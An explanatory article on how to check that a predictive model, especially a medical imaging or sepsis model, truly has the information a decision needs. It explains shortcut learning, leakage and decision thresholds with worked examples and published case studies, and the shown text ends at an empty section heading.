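# Checking that a model has the information it needs before trusting it with high-stakes decisions

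## What does it mean for a model to have the information a decision needs?

A predictive model takes recorded facts about a case, such as a scan, a voice recording or the fields of a loan application, and estimates something its user does not yet know, such as whether a patient is ill or a borrower will repay. Before anyone relies on the model, its developers normally run it on cases whose answers they already have and count how often it is right. This count can mislead because a model sometimes scores well when the recorded facts contain little or nothing of what the decision depends on, as something incidental in the data correlates with the answers. Where an error means an untreated cancer or a needless operation, someone has to check for this separately from measuring accuracy, before the model is used on patients.

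Researchers have tried to detect Alzheimer's disease from recordings of people talking, such as those in the Pitt corpus. Jouaiti and Ma (2026) report in *All I Hear is Noise?* that Liu and colleagues found that classification from only the silent stretches of those recordings reached nearly 100% accuracy. Silence may hold a little real evidence, since people with dementia might pause for longer, but hardly enough to explain that accuracy. More likely, the recordings of patients and of healthy people differed in background noise, microphone or processing. Because the full recordings contain the same differences, a near-perfect score on them would not show that a model had learned anything about speech.

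Jouaiti and Ma made the same comparison on five other collections, with mixed results. In one set of recordings, of people with and without dysarthria (a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control), a classifier scored 0.90 on the non-speech segments and 0.82 on the full audio, where 1 is perfect. But that collection has only 15 speakers, and the test used about a fifth of them, or three people. The results were closer to what one would hope to see in smartphone recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, with scores of 0.59 on non-speech segments and 0.74 on full audio.

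### Terms

The *target* is what the decision-maker needs to know. Data sets often hold something slightly different. In the depression recordings among Jouaiti and Ma's five collections, the target would be whether the speaker is depressed, but the files hold a questionnaire result, and a score of 10 or more counts as depression. The *label* is the recorded value that stands in for the target in training and testing. The *inputs* are whatever the model receives about a case. They are *sufficient* for a decision if they are available when someone has to make it and they narrow down the target enough to keep the error rate acceptable.

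Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. Researchers also report the *AUC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (an ill patient, say) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a good AUC and still greatly overestimate or underestimate everyone's risk.

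A *spurious cue* is a feature that predicts the label in the available data for reasons that will not hold when the model is used. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) deliberately created one by mixing a cough into only the clips labelled "happy" in a collection of emotional speech. The AUC for recognising happy clips rose from 0.761 to 0.943, although the coughs added no evidence of happiness and may have covered some of it. A developer who looked only at the AUC would have thought the model much improved.

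A model that relies on a spurious cue has learned a *shortcut*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, discuss a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Water in the background is the wrong evidence if the task is to judge by the bird, even though waterbirds do spend more time on water, but it is the right evidence if the task is to judge by habitat. Steinmann and colleagues therefore call a correlation spurious whenever the feature is irrelevant to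 the intended task, even if the correlation is real. For someone about to act on a prediction, it is usually more useful to know whether the reason behind the correlation will persist, so here "spurious" describes a correlation whose reason will not persist.

*Leakage* is information that a model receives in development or testing but would not have at the time of the decision. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect diabetes using patient records that include current prescriptions. An insulin prescription predicts diabetes very well because insulin treats the disease, but doctors prescribe it after the diagnosis, so an undiagnosed patient's record won't include it.

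### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that a model "has the information" may mean that the inputs contain it, that the model uses it, or that the relation between inputs and target will hold where they intend to use the model. Even a high score on an ordinary test shows only that something in the inputs predicts the label in data collected the same way as the training data.

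Geirhos and colleagues built a toy case that separates the first two. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every picture showed the shape clearly, so the inputs contained the information the task needed. But in the training pictures the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the network learned to go by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers changed the arrangement, its accuracy fell to chance. As they point out, at least three rules fit the original pictures (go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and testing a model on more pictures of the same kind can't show which rule it has learned.

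Psychologists met this problem in the early 1900s with Hans, a horse who tapped out answers to sums for German audiences. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* reports that when Hans was shown written numbers, he answered 98% correctly if the questioner knew the number and 8% if the questioner did not. Hans was stopping when the questioner's head made a tiny upward jerk. Machine-learning researchers now call it a Clever Hans effect when a model takes its answers from such a cue. The comparison fits well because Hans relied on the cue even though the number was in front of him the whole time.

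The remedy depends on which claim fails. If the inputs lack the information, more training won't help, and someone has to measure something else. If the inputs contain it but the model relies on a shortcut, different training data or a different method may help. If the model uses a real relation that changes from one clinic to the next, it may need to be adjusted for each clinic or used only in certain clinics.

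### The best that any model can do

The claim that the inputs contain the information can be stated mathematically. X stands for the inputs and Y for the target, with Y = 1 for an ill patient and Y = 0 for a healthy one. Among all patients with the same X, the proportion who are ill is P(Y=1|X), the probability of illness given the inputs, or P for short.

A model receives only X, so it has no means of telling these patients apart. If it answers "ill" for all of them, it is wrong for a proportion 1 − P. If it answers "healthy", it is wrong for a proportion P. Choosing at random between the two answers gives an error rate somewhere in between. The best it can do for this group is therefore the smaller of the two numbers, and averaging over all patients gives the *irreducible error*:

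irreducible error = average of min(P, 1 − P)

Statisticians call this the Bayes error rate. A larger model or more training cases cannot reduce the error below this rate, but different inputs can. The rate is zero only if the inputs determine the answer in every case. In practice, nobody knows P exactly, and estimating the rate from a limited number of cases is hard.

In an invented example, a clinic has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and the model's only input is age group.

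| Age group | Patients | Ill | Healthy | Risk of illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 400 | 80 | 320 | 20% |
| Younger | 600 | 20 | 580 | 3.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

"Healthy" is the better guess in both groups. It is wrong for 80 older patients and 20 younger ones, so the irreducible error is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. A model that predicts "healthy" for everyone is therefore 90% accurate, the highest accuracy possible with these inputs, even though it identifies none of the ill patients.

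To calculate the AUC, we pair each of the 100 ill patients with each of the 900 healthy ones, which gives 90,000 pairs. Ranking by age puts the ill patient higher when that patient is in the older group and the healthy one is in the younger group, which happens in 80 × 580 = 46,400 pairs. The two tie when they are in the same age group, which happens in 80 × 320 + 20 × 580 = 37,200 pairs, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore (46,400 + 18,600) / 90,000, or about 0.72. This is also the highest AUC a model can reach from age group alone, because two groups don't allow a finer ranking.

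This model's accuracy of 90% and AUC of 0.72 are both correct, but the clinic can't tell from either figure what it may do to a patient.

### When the risk is high enough to act

Suppose the choice is between acting (testing, treating, operating) and leaving the patient alone. Acting on a healthy patient has a cost, the cost of a needless action. Leaving an ill patient alone has another, the cost of a missed case. Each cost is the difference from what the right choice would have brought for that same patient. For somebody whose risk is P, acting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × (cost of a needless action), and not acting has an expected cost of P × (cost of a missed case). Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

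act when P > (cost of a needless action) / (cost of a needless action + cost of a missed case)

In medicine, the rule goes back to Pauker and Kassirer (1975). Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is what an ill patient gains from treatment and H is what a healthy patient loses from it. The two forms are equivalent, with B as the loss from a missed case and H as the loss from a needless action.

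In the clinic example, suppose the action is a cheap follow-up test. The staff judge that a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless test, which puts the threshold for testing at 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Older patients, at 20%, are above it and younger ones, at 3.3%, are below it. If a needless test counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed case as 9, testing nobody and testing everybody each lead to 900 units. Testing only the older patients leads to 500, with 320 from needless tests and 180 from the 20 ill patients missed in the younger group. Knowing the age group did not improve accuracy, but it reduces the total harm by nearly half. Clinical researchers use the same kind of weighing to calculate a summary score called net benefit.

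Suppose instead that the action is an operation, and that operating on a healthy patient is as bad as failing to operate on an ill one. The threshold for operating is then a 50% chance of illness, and no patient's predicted risk reaches it. Four out of five operations on older patients would be needless. With age as the only input, the best policy is to operate on no one, so all 100 ill patients go without surgery. The table, the accuracy and the AUC are the same as before, but inputs that were good enough for deciding whom to offer the test are useless for deciding whom to operate on. We therefore can't judge whether a model has enough information until we know which decision it will be used for.

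Age group changes the choice only if the threshold lies between 3.3% and 20%, which means a missed case is between 4 and 29 times as bad as a needless test. Above 29, the clinic should test everybody, and below 4, it should test nobody. If the staff cannot accept that 20 ill younger patients go untested, then either the ratio of nine was too low or they need another input.

Thresholds vary a great deal in practice. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat suspected malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill and needs quick treatment, but want near certainty before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. The threshold can also differ between cases of the same decision. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, considers a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. Approving a fraudulent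 payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 23%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes just under 4%, so it will often be right to refuse payments that are probably legitimate.

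Doctors can also usually order a test instead of choosing between treatment and doing nothing. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains the two thresholds that Pauker and colleagues described in 1980. Below the test threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the treatment threshold, the doctor treats without further tests, and between the two, the doctor tests. The older patients in the example fall in that middle range, so the sensible response is to get more information before deciding whether to operate.

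Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula assumes the probability of disease and the consequences are independent. That assumption fails when the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot in a patient who has already had one, and the calculation then counts the same harm twice. For those cases they derive a different rule, which is to treat when the risk of the event exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. If a drug seriously harmed 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots (invented figures again), the threshold would be 2.5%. Many predictive models forecast events of this type, so a clinic that uses the standard formula with them may set the wrong threshold. The rule also gives equal weight to harms and benefits unless someone adds the patient's preferences.

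Even a correct threshold can lead to bad decisions if the probabilities people compare with it are out of date. Suppose the clinic takes its age rule into a screening programme where 2% of people are ill instead of 10%, while the share of older people among the ill and among the healthy stays the same. Of 1,000 people screened, 20 are ill, 16 of them older, and about 348 of the 980 healthy people are also older. The risk for an older person is now 16 in 364, or 4.4%, so nobody reaches the 10% threshold and the test is no longer worth offering to anyone, although the AUC is still 0.72. Elkan gives a formula that corrects the probabilities for a new overall rate of illness, assuming nothing else about the population has changed. We cannot tell from the old test data whether that assumption holds in the screening programme.

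## How can a model score well without that information?

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. Hospital A specialises in lung disease, and 900 of its images show the disease. Hospital B sees mostly healthy people, and only 100 of its images show it. The hospitals use different scanners, which produce slightly different contrast and borders, so the source of each image is easy to identify.

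A model that detects only the scanner can label every image from A diseased and every image from B healthy. These labels are correct for 900 of the 1,000 images from each hospital, so the model's accuracy is 90%. To find its AUC, we pair each of the 1,000 ill patients with each of the 1,000 healthy ones. In 900 × 900 = 810,000 of the million pairs, the ill patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, and the model ranks them correctly. In 180,000 pairs, both patients come from the same hospital and tie. In the remaining 10,000, the model ranks them incorrectly. Counting ties as half, the AUC is (810,000 + 90,000) / 1,000,000, or 0.90.

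Within either hospital, though, every patient gets the same score, so the AUC there is 0.5. A doctor at A who wants to know which of her patients are ill learns nothing from the model. She would not notice this problem from the model's accuracy at A, because calling everyone there ill is right 90% of the time.

### Why training favours the cue and testing misses it

Training pushes a model towards whatever rule makes few errors on the training images. Suppose the X-rays also show a real sign of the disease, which appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals. A model could use the hospital, the sign or both:

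| What the model uses | Accuracy | AUC, hospitals together | AUC within either hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | 90% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Sign only | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both | 90% | 0.95 | 0.80 |

A developer who compared the first two models on their overall results would pick the one that is useless to doctors. A model that uses both the hospital and the sign is no more accurate than one that uses the hospital alone. At A, even the patients without the sign are more often ill than healthy (180 against 80), so the most accurate answer there is "ill" for everyone, whatever the image shows. The overall AUC rises only from 0.90 to 0.95, because 82% of the pairs contain one patient from each hospital, and ranking patients by scanner already puts nearly all of those pairs in the right order.

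Developers usually test a model on images chosen at random and kept out of training. If they set aside a fifth of this collection, the test set will have about 200 images from each hospital, with disease in about 180 of A's and 20 of B's. Every figure in the table will come out the same, apart from chance variation. A random split catches a model that has memorised individual images, because the test images are new to it. But the link between hospital and disease is equally strong in the training and test images. Repeating the split, or collecting ten times as many images from the same two hospitals, only measures the same misleading figure more precisely. To expose the problem, developers have to score each hospital separately or find images in which the link is different.

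*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech et al., 2018) found nearly this pattern in real X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A model trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's and 0.733 on the NIH's when each was tested separately. Ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images. The trained model scored 0.815 at a third site, in Indiana, so it had probably learned something real about pneumonia, but much less than 0.931 suggests.

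### A cue that matches the label perfectly

In the two-hospital example, 200 of the 2,000 images break the rule. Many researchers who built COVID-19 detectors in 2020 took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so their data had no such exceptions. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020; *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) to find out what the resulting models learned.

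The first dataset took its 408 positive images from GitHub-COVID, a public repository of X-rays collected from scientific articles and websites. Its 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center. The researchers intended the second dataset as a fairer case, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain. Its 1,596 positives came from several hospitals around Valencia and its 96,270 negatives from one hospital there.

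DeGrave and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network on each dataset, then tested it on unseen images from the same dataset and on images from the other one. They report that the average AUC fell from 0.992 on the same dataset to 0.76 on the other for networks trained on the first dataset, and from 0.995 to 0.70 for networks trained on the second. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance in the first case and about three-fifths in the second.

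The researchers had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer spurious cues, but models trained on either dataset did badly on the other. One possible reason is that the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back in 58.1% of the positive Spanish images but only 4.7% of the negative ones. Labeling every front-to-back image positive and the rest negative would give an AUC of about 0.77 without using any information from the lungs.

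A fall in performance at a new hospital can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested some of them. Simpler models showed the same fall, so the network's size did not explain it. Performance also fell when the researchers counted as positive only the Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They tested this because the Spanish positives had laboratory-confirmed infections that might not show on an X-ray, whereas images printed in articles probably do show the disease.

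To find the cues, the researchers made maps of the pixels that most influenced each prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. They then trained a second kind of network to turn negative images into ones that would pass for positive, and vice versa. It changed the opacity of the lungs, which is real evidence, but it also frequently added or removed the letters and altered the borders.

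Neither method proves by itself that a classifier depends on a side marker, so the researchers edited the images by hand. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's estimate for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. The positive patient's estimate fell only from nearly 100% to about 99%. Moving the shoulders in another negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in images from the positive source, also raised the estimate, though it stayed below 1%. Because these tests used single images, they show that the model responds to such cues but not how often a cue decides the answer.

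DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Their reasons are that half of the performance disappeared on external images, and that some of the rest may have come from cues the two datasets share, such as the patient's position. "Minority" is more a judgement than a measurement, because an AUC does not divide neatly into real and spurious parts. Shared cues also limit what external validation (testing on data from other places or periods) can show, because a model can pass such a test while still relying on a shortcut.

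Better training methods could not have fixed these models. Janizek told the University of Washington's computer-science school (Allen School, 2021) that techniques for reducing a cue's influence stop working when the cue and the outcome match perfectly. If every image from one source is positive and every image from the other is negative, there is no way to separate the effect of the source from the effect of the disease without collecting different images.

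*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast gave away the label in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection put together by computer scientists, but not in three put together by medical professionals. The faulty models probably did little harm to patients. According to Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts*, at least one of them reached several hospitals, but DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

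### Cues that survive attempts to remove them

The COVID-19 models were at least trained to detect a real disease. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained small networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans, something the image should contain no evidence of. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease, and numbered more than 25,000 according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

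The AUC was 0.63 for refried beans, which is not far above chance, and 0.73 for beer. If the researchers had reported 0.73 for an early sign of arthritis, few readers would have been suspicious. Hill told Ocean State Media that people presume such an association "must be from something in the physiology", when it need not be.

Hill and colleagues traced the predictions to several other variables that the images reveal. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a news release from the researchers' institution, mentions differences in X-ray equipment and the markers of each clinical site, and Hill adds that a network could even learn the year of the X-ray. Diets differ between cities and change over the years, so the place and year of an X-ray give a weak clue to what the patient drinks.

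Removing the cues helped only slightly. When the researchers prevented a network from learning one of them, Hill says, it learned another that it had previously ignored. We would expect this if the cues overlap. A site has its own machines, markers and habits of positioning patients, and each of these reveals the site. Cropping out the markers still leaves the machine's typical contrast throughout the rest of the image. The study therefore gives a reason to doubt that a dataset is free of shortcuts just because someone has removed the visible ones.

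### How much of a score the cues can explain

Any success with beer and beans is suspicious, but when a disease does show on X-rays, it is harder to tell how much of the score comes from the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, using 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. They also had records of each patient's age, sex, body mass index, pain and whether they had recently fallen, along with many details of the hospital's routine, such as the department, the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

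Their network could predict every one of these variables from the image better than chance. Its AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.79 for the priority orders and 0.78 for the fracture itself. The researchers then tried to predict fractures without the image. The patient variables alone gave an AUC of 0.79. The hospital variables alone, which included the scanner model and the priority orders, gave 0.89, higher than the 0.78 from the X-ray. Adding the image to the hospital variables brought no improvement.

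The image model might still have been detecting the fractures themselves. To check, Badgeley and colleagues built test sets in which the other variables could not help. For each of the 207 test images with a fracture, they picked a fracture-free image from a patient as similar as possible in age, sex and other variables. If the two groups have the same mix of ages and scanners, a model can separate them only by something else in the image.

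| Variables balanced in the test set | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have had a slight ability to detect fractures, but the test could not distinguish its performance from guessing. The second row shows how a partial check can mislead. Many researchers who balance a test set do so for age and sex, which here would have made the model look sound.

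Hip X-rays can contain the information a model needs. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the balancing on a model by Gale and colleagues, trained on emergency patients in Australia, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after. They could balance fewer variables in the Australian data, so this test was less strict, but a fall like the one at Mount Sinai would have been hard to miss. Gale's team had cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The Mount Sinai network received the whole X-ray, shrunk to 299 × 299 pixels, and learned from only 572 images with fractures, which software had labelled from doctors' notes. Shrinking an image can erase a thin fracture line, so the archived X-rays may have contained enough information even though the smaller versions given to the model did not.

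### Whether newer models still behave this way

These studies date from 2018 to 2024, and their networks are small by current standards. Many developers of medical imaging systems now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a very large number of images, and adapt it to a particular task. There is some evidence that training on images from many hospitals makes any one hospital's habits less important, but it has not removed the problem.

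The most direct evidence comes from pathology, where laboratories stain thin slices of tissue and photograph them under a microscope. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten public foundation models. Each model turns an image into a list of numbers, and similar lists should mean similar tissue. In all ten models, the numbers strongly reflected the medical centre that had prepared the slide and predicted the centre more accurately than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on these models made mistakes, the cause was often another image from the same centre that showed a different kind of tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy in nine of the ten models, and that biological features outweighed the centre in only one model, and only slightly.

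The same paper summarises a later comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust. Correcting the stain colours and adjusting the models' numbers for each centre did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

The hospital can be identified from a model's numbers even if the model does not use it to make predictions. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, makes this distinction, which also explains why Badgeley's AUC of 1.00 for the scanner did not show reliance by itself and the balanced test sets were needed to test for it. For the pathology models, there is also evidence of reliance. According to the review, Kömen and colleagues deliberately linked centres to labels in the training data, and errors increased as the technical cues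 became more useful for predicting the labels. The review also describes a training method that made pathology models more robust to differences between scanners, so this behaviour can be changed.

*RoentMod* (2025) describes how a chest X-ray model can use one real medical finding, rather than a cue about the hospital, as a substitute for another. This can happen because current models usually learn to report many findings at once, and some findings often occur together. The researchers edited real X-rays with an image generator and concluded from the models' responses that state-of-the-art systems "may use shortcut learning". That conclusion is more cautious than the one about the COVID-19 models.

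We can't tell from the wider literature how common the problem is. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and found that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither tested for shortcuts nor reported on them. A shortcut also has wider consequences in a foundation model than in a network trained for one task. *SHORTKIT-ML* notes that a shortcut in the original model can carry over into every system built on it.

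### When an unexpected cue is legitimate

A cue that surprises a radiologist may still carry real information about the patient. *RoentMod* notes that models can estimate age, sex and body size from an X-ray, all of which are features of the patient's body. Even the beer result could be partly biological, if men and women in the study differed in how often they drank beer and the model could infer sex from the knee X-rays. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that a scanner, stain or hospital can be associated with meaningless artefacts, but also with how severe the disease is, how visible it is or why a doctor referred the patient. For example, sicker patients may go to a different machine, in which case the machine used is evidence of how sick a patient is.

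So we can't tell whether a cue is legitimate from its type or from an expert's surprise at it. A cue is useful to a doctor only if it still means the same thing where she uses the model and adds to what she already knows.

The hospital in the opening example could pass the first of these tests for a while. As long as A treats mostly ill patients and keeps its scanner, an image from A has a 90% chance of showing the disease. If A buys the scanner that B uses, the model will start labeling A's patients healthy, even though the patients haven't changed. Similarly, the priority mark on an X-ray order predicts fractures only while doctors keep the same habits. If a hospital began to mark every order as urgent, the mark would no longer help predict fractures. Age is a more durable predictor, since older people will keep breaking their hips more often than younger people.

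Age tends to fail the second test, because it is already on the patient's chart. Priority orders fail it more strikingly, because a doctor marks an order as urgent when she suspects something serious, and a model that uses the mark repeats her suspicion as if it were new evidence. Such signals can be strong. In a study of blood tests by Agniel and colleagues, which Badgeley and colleagues cite, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did for 68% of the tests associated with patients' deaths. The timing would be useful to an insurer who knows nothing else about the patient, but not to the doctor who ordered a test in the middle of the night, since she already knows why she ordered it then.

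Badgeley and colleagues therefore distinguish between two uses. A system that acts on its own can benefit from patient and hospital variables, and it doesn't much matter whether anyone knows it uses them, as long as those variables keep the same relationship to the diagnosis. If the system instead gives a radiologist a score to weigh along with other evidence, hidden use of the same variables causes double counting. In an invented example, 3% of patients have a fracture, and one patient's age and recent fall multiply her odds by five, which puts her risk at about 13%. The image model detects only her age and signs of the fall in the X-ray, so its score also implies odds five times as high. A radiologist who treats the score as separate evidence multiplies by five again and gets about 44%. At that risk, the radiologist might order an operation or an expensive scan that would not be ordered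 at 13%.

The researchers simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as though the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together, which could account for the overlap between them. That loss is small, but the AUC would not reflect most of the exaggeration in the predicted risks.

The results also show that whether a score adds anything depends on what the recipient already knows. Adding the image to the patient variables raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.86, but adding it to the hospital variables contributed nothing. A radiologist who knows the patient's age and history, but not which scanners are associated with fractures, might therefore benefit somewhat from the model as long as the hospital keeps the same scanners and routines.

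## Do the recorded inputs and labels fit the decision?

Any radiographer at Mount Sinai could probably have told Badgeley and colleagues, before they trained anything, that doctors mark an X-ray order as urgent when they already suspect something serious. Developers can find many problems this cheaply, by asking how each value got into the data. It helps to go about it in a fixed order:

1. Write down the decision, who makes it and at what moment.
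2. For each field, find out who enters it, when and why.
3. Remove every value that would not exist yet at that moment.
4. Compare the label with the target.
5. Ask experts to decide a sample of cases from exactly what the model receives.

The moment comes first because nobody can say which values are available until it is fixed. Take an invented hospital ward where a nurse has to decide at 2 p.m. whether to call a doctor to check a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Four of the fields might look like this:

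| Field | Who records it, and when | Why | At 2 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Nurse, every four hours | Routine | Keep |
| White-cell count | Laboratory, at 3 p.m., from blood taken at 1 p.m. | Routine | Remove, as there is no result yet |
| Order for a lactate test | Doctor, at 1.30 p.m. | The doctor suspects sepsis | Available, but it reveals the suspicion |
| Diagnosis code | Billing clerk, after the patient goes home | Payment | Remove |

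If the database stores only the time when the nurse took the blood, a developer who keeps everything dated before 2 p.m. will include a white-cell count that nobody had seen by then. Fields that staff later correct cause a similar problem. If a doctor rewrites the "reason for admission" after making the diagnosis, the new text appears in the archive as if it had been there from the start. Developers can catch both problems by saving copies of the live records at the moment of decision for a few weeks and comparing them with what the archive later shows for the same patients.

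Recorded values can also be missing or wrong. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) examined a text field that often gives the direction from which an X-ray was taken. Only 56.5% of 22,274 images had a direction recorded in that field, and in 2.9% of those, a side view would have been labelled as frontal. Beam direction was one of the likely cues in the COVID-19 collections, so a developer who relied on this field to check for that cue could have missed it. Software can do part of this checking, but it can't show why a doctor ordered a test.

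The lactate order is the hardest row in the table to judge. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and doctors measure it when they suspect sepsis. The order is already in the record at 2 p.m., so removing later values leaves it in. But like the urgent mark on an X-ray order, it reflects a doctor's suspicion, so a model that relies on it will mostly alert staff to patients they have already noticed.

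### Sepsis alerts that came after the doctors' suspicion

This happened with the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released it in 2018. The model gives each patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results covering 922,754 patients or stays and found a similar AUC of 0.65, though results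 varied greatly between hospitals.

The label explains part of the gap between Epic's figures and these. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the result was a model of "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". He said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little use to hospitals or patients.

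Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then measured how much the model's performance depended on doctors having already acted. They used 77,582 stays at the same health system, 3,766 of them (4.9%) with sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score before a cut-off time, and they moved the cut-off earlier in two steps. In the last row of the table, the cut-off is the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood), or the moment the patient met the criteria for sepsis if that came sooner.

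| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of alerts were correct. About the same share of all patients had sepsis, so the alerts were about as accurate as picking patients at random.

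The middle row shows the usual way to test such a model, which excludes everything after the onset of sepsis. But in 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, doctors placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the formal criteria. Half of the patients who had antibiotics ordered had the order at least 55 minutes before meeting the criteria. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so for many patients its score could rise because a doctor had started treatment. Test orders also reveal a doctor's suspicion. When Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the first blood culture, the AUC was 0.53, compared with 0.61 when they counted only scores from before the first order for fluids. They suggest that doctors order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

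The fall may also have occurred because less is known about a patient early in a stay. At the first sign of treatment, sepsis patients had a median of 22 orders on record, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. The researchers therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar facts, but not orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So more than half of the Epic model's fall may be due to the difficulty of predicting sepsis early, and the rest to its reliance on what doctors had done.

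The scoring method may also have helped push the AUC below 0.5. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, whereas patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours and had many more chances to reach a high score. That wouldn't make the model usable, though, since a hospital would face the same false alarms over those long stays.

A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's, a trade publication, that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published on its benefits to patients. In the best-known example, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts. That study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis cases from billing codes. If the alerts led doctors to record more mild cases, the death rate would fall even if care did not improve.

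### What changed in the revised model

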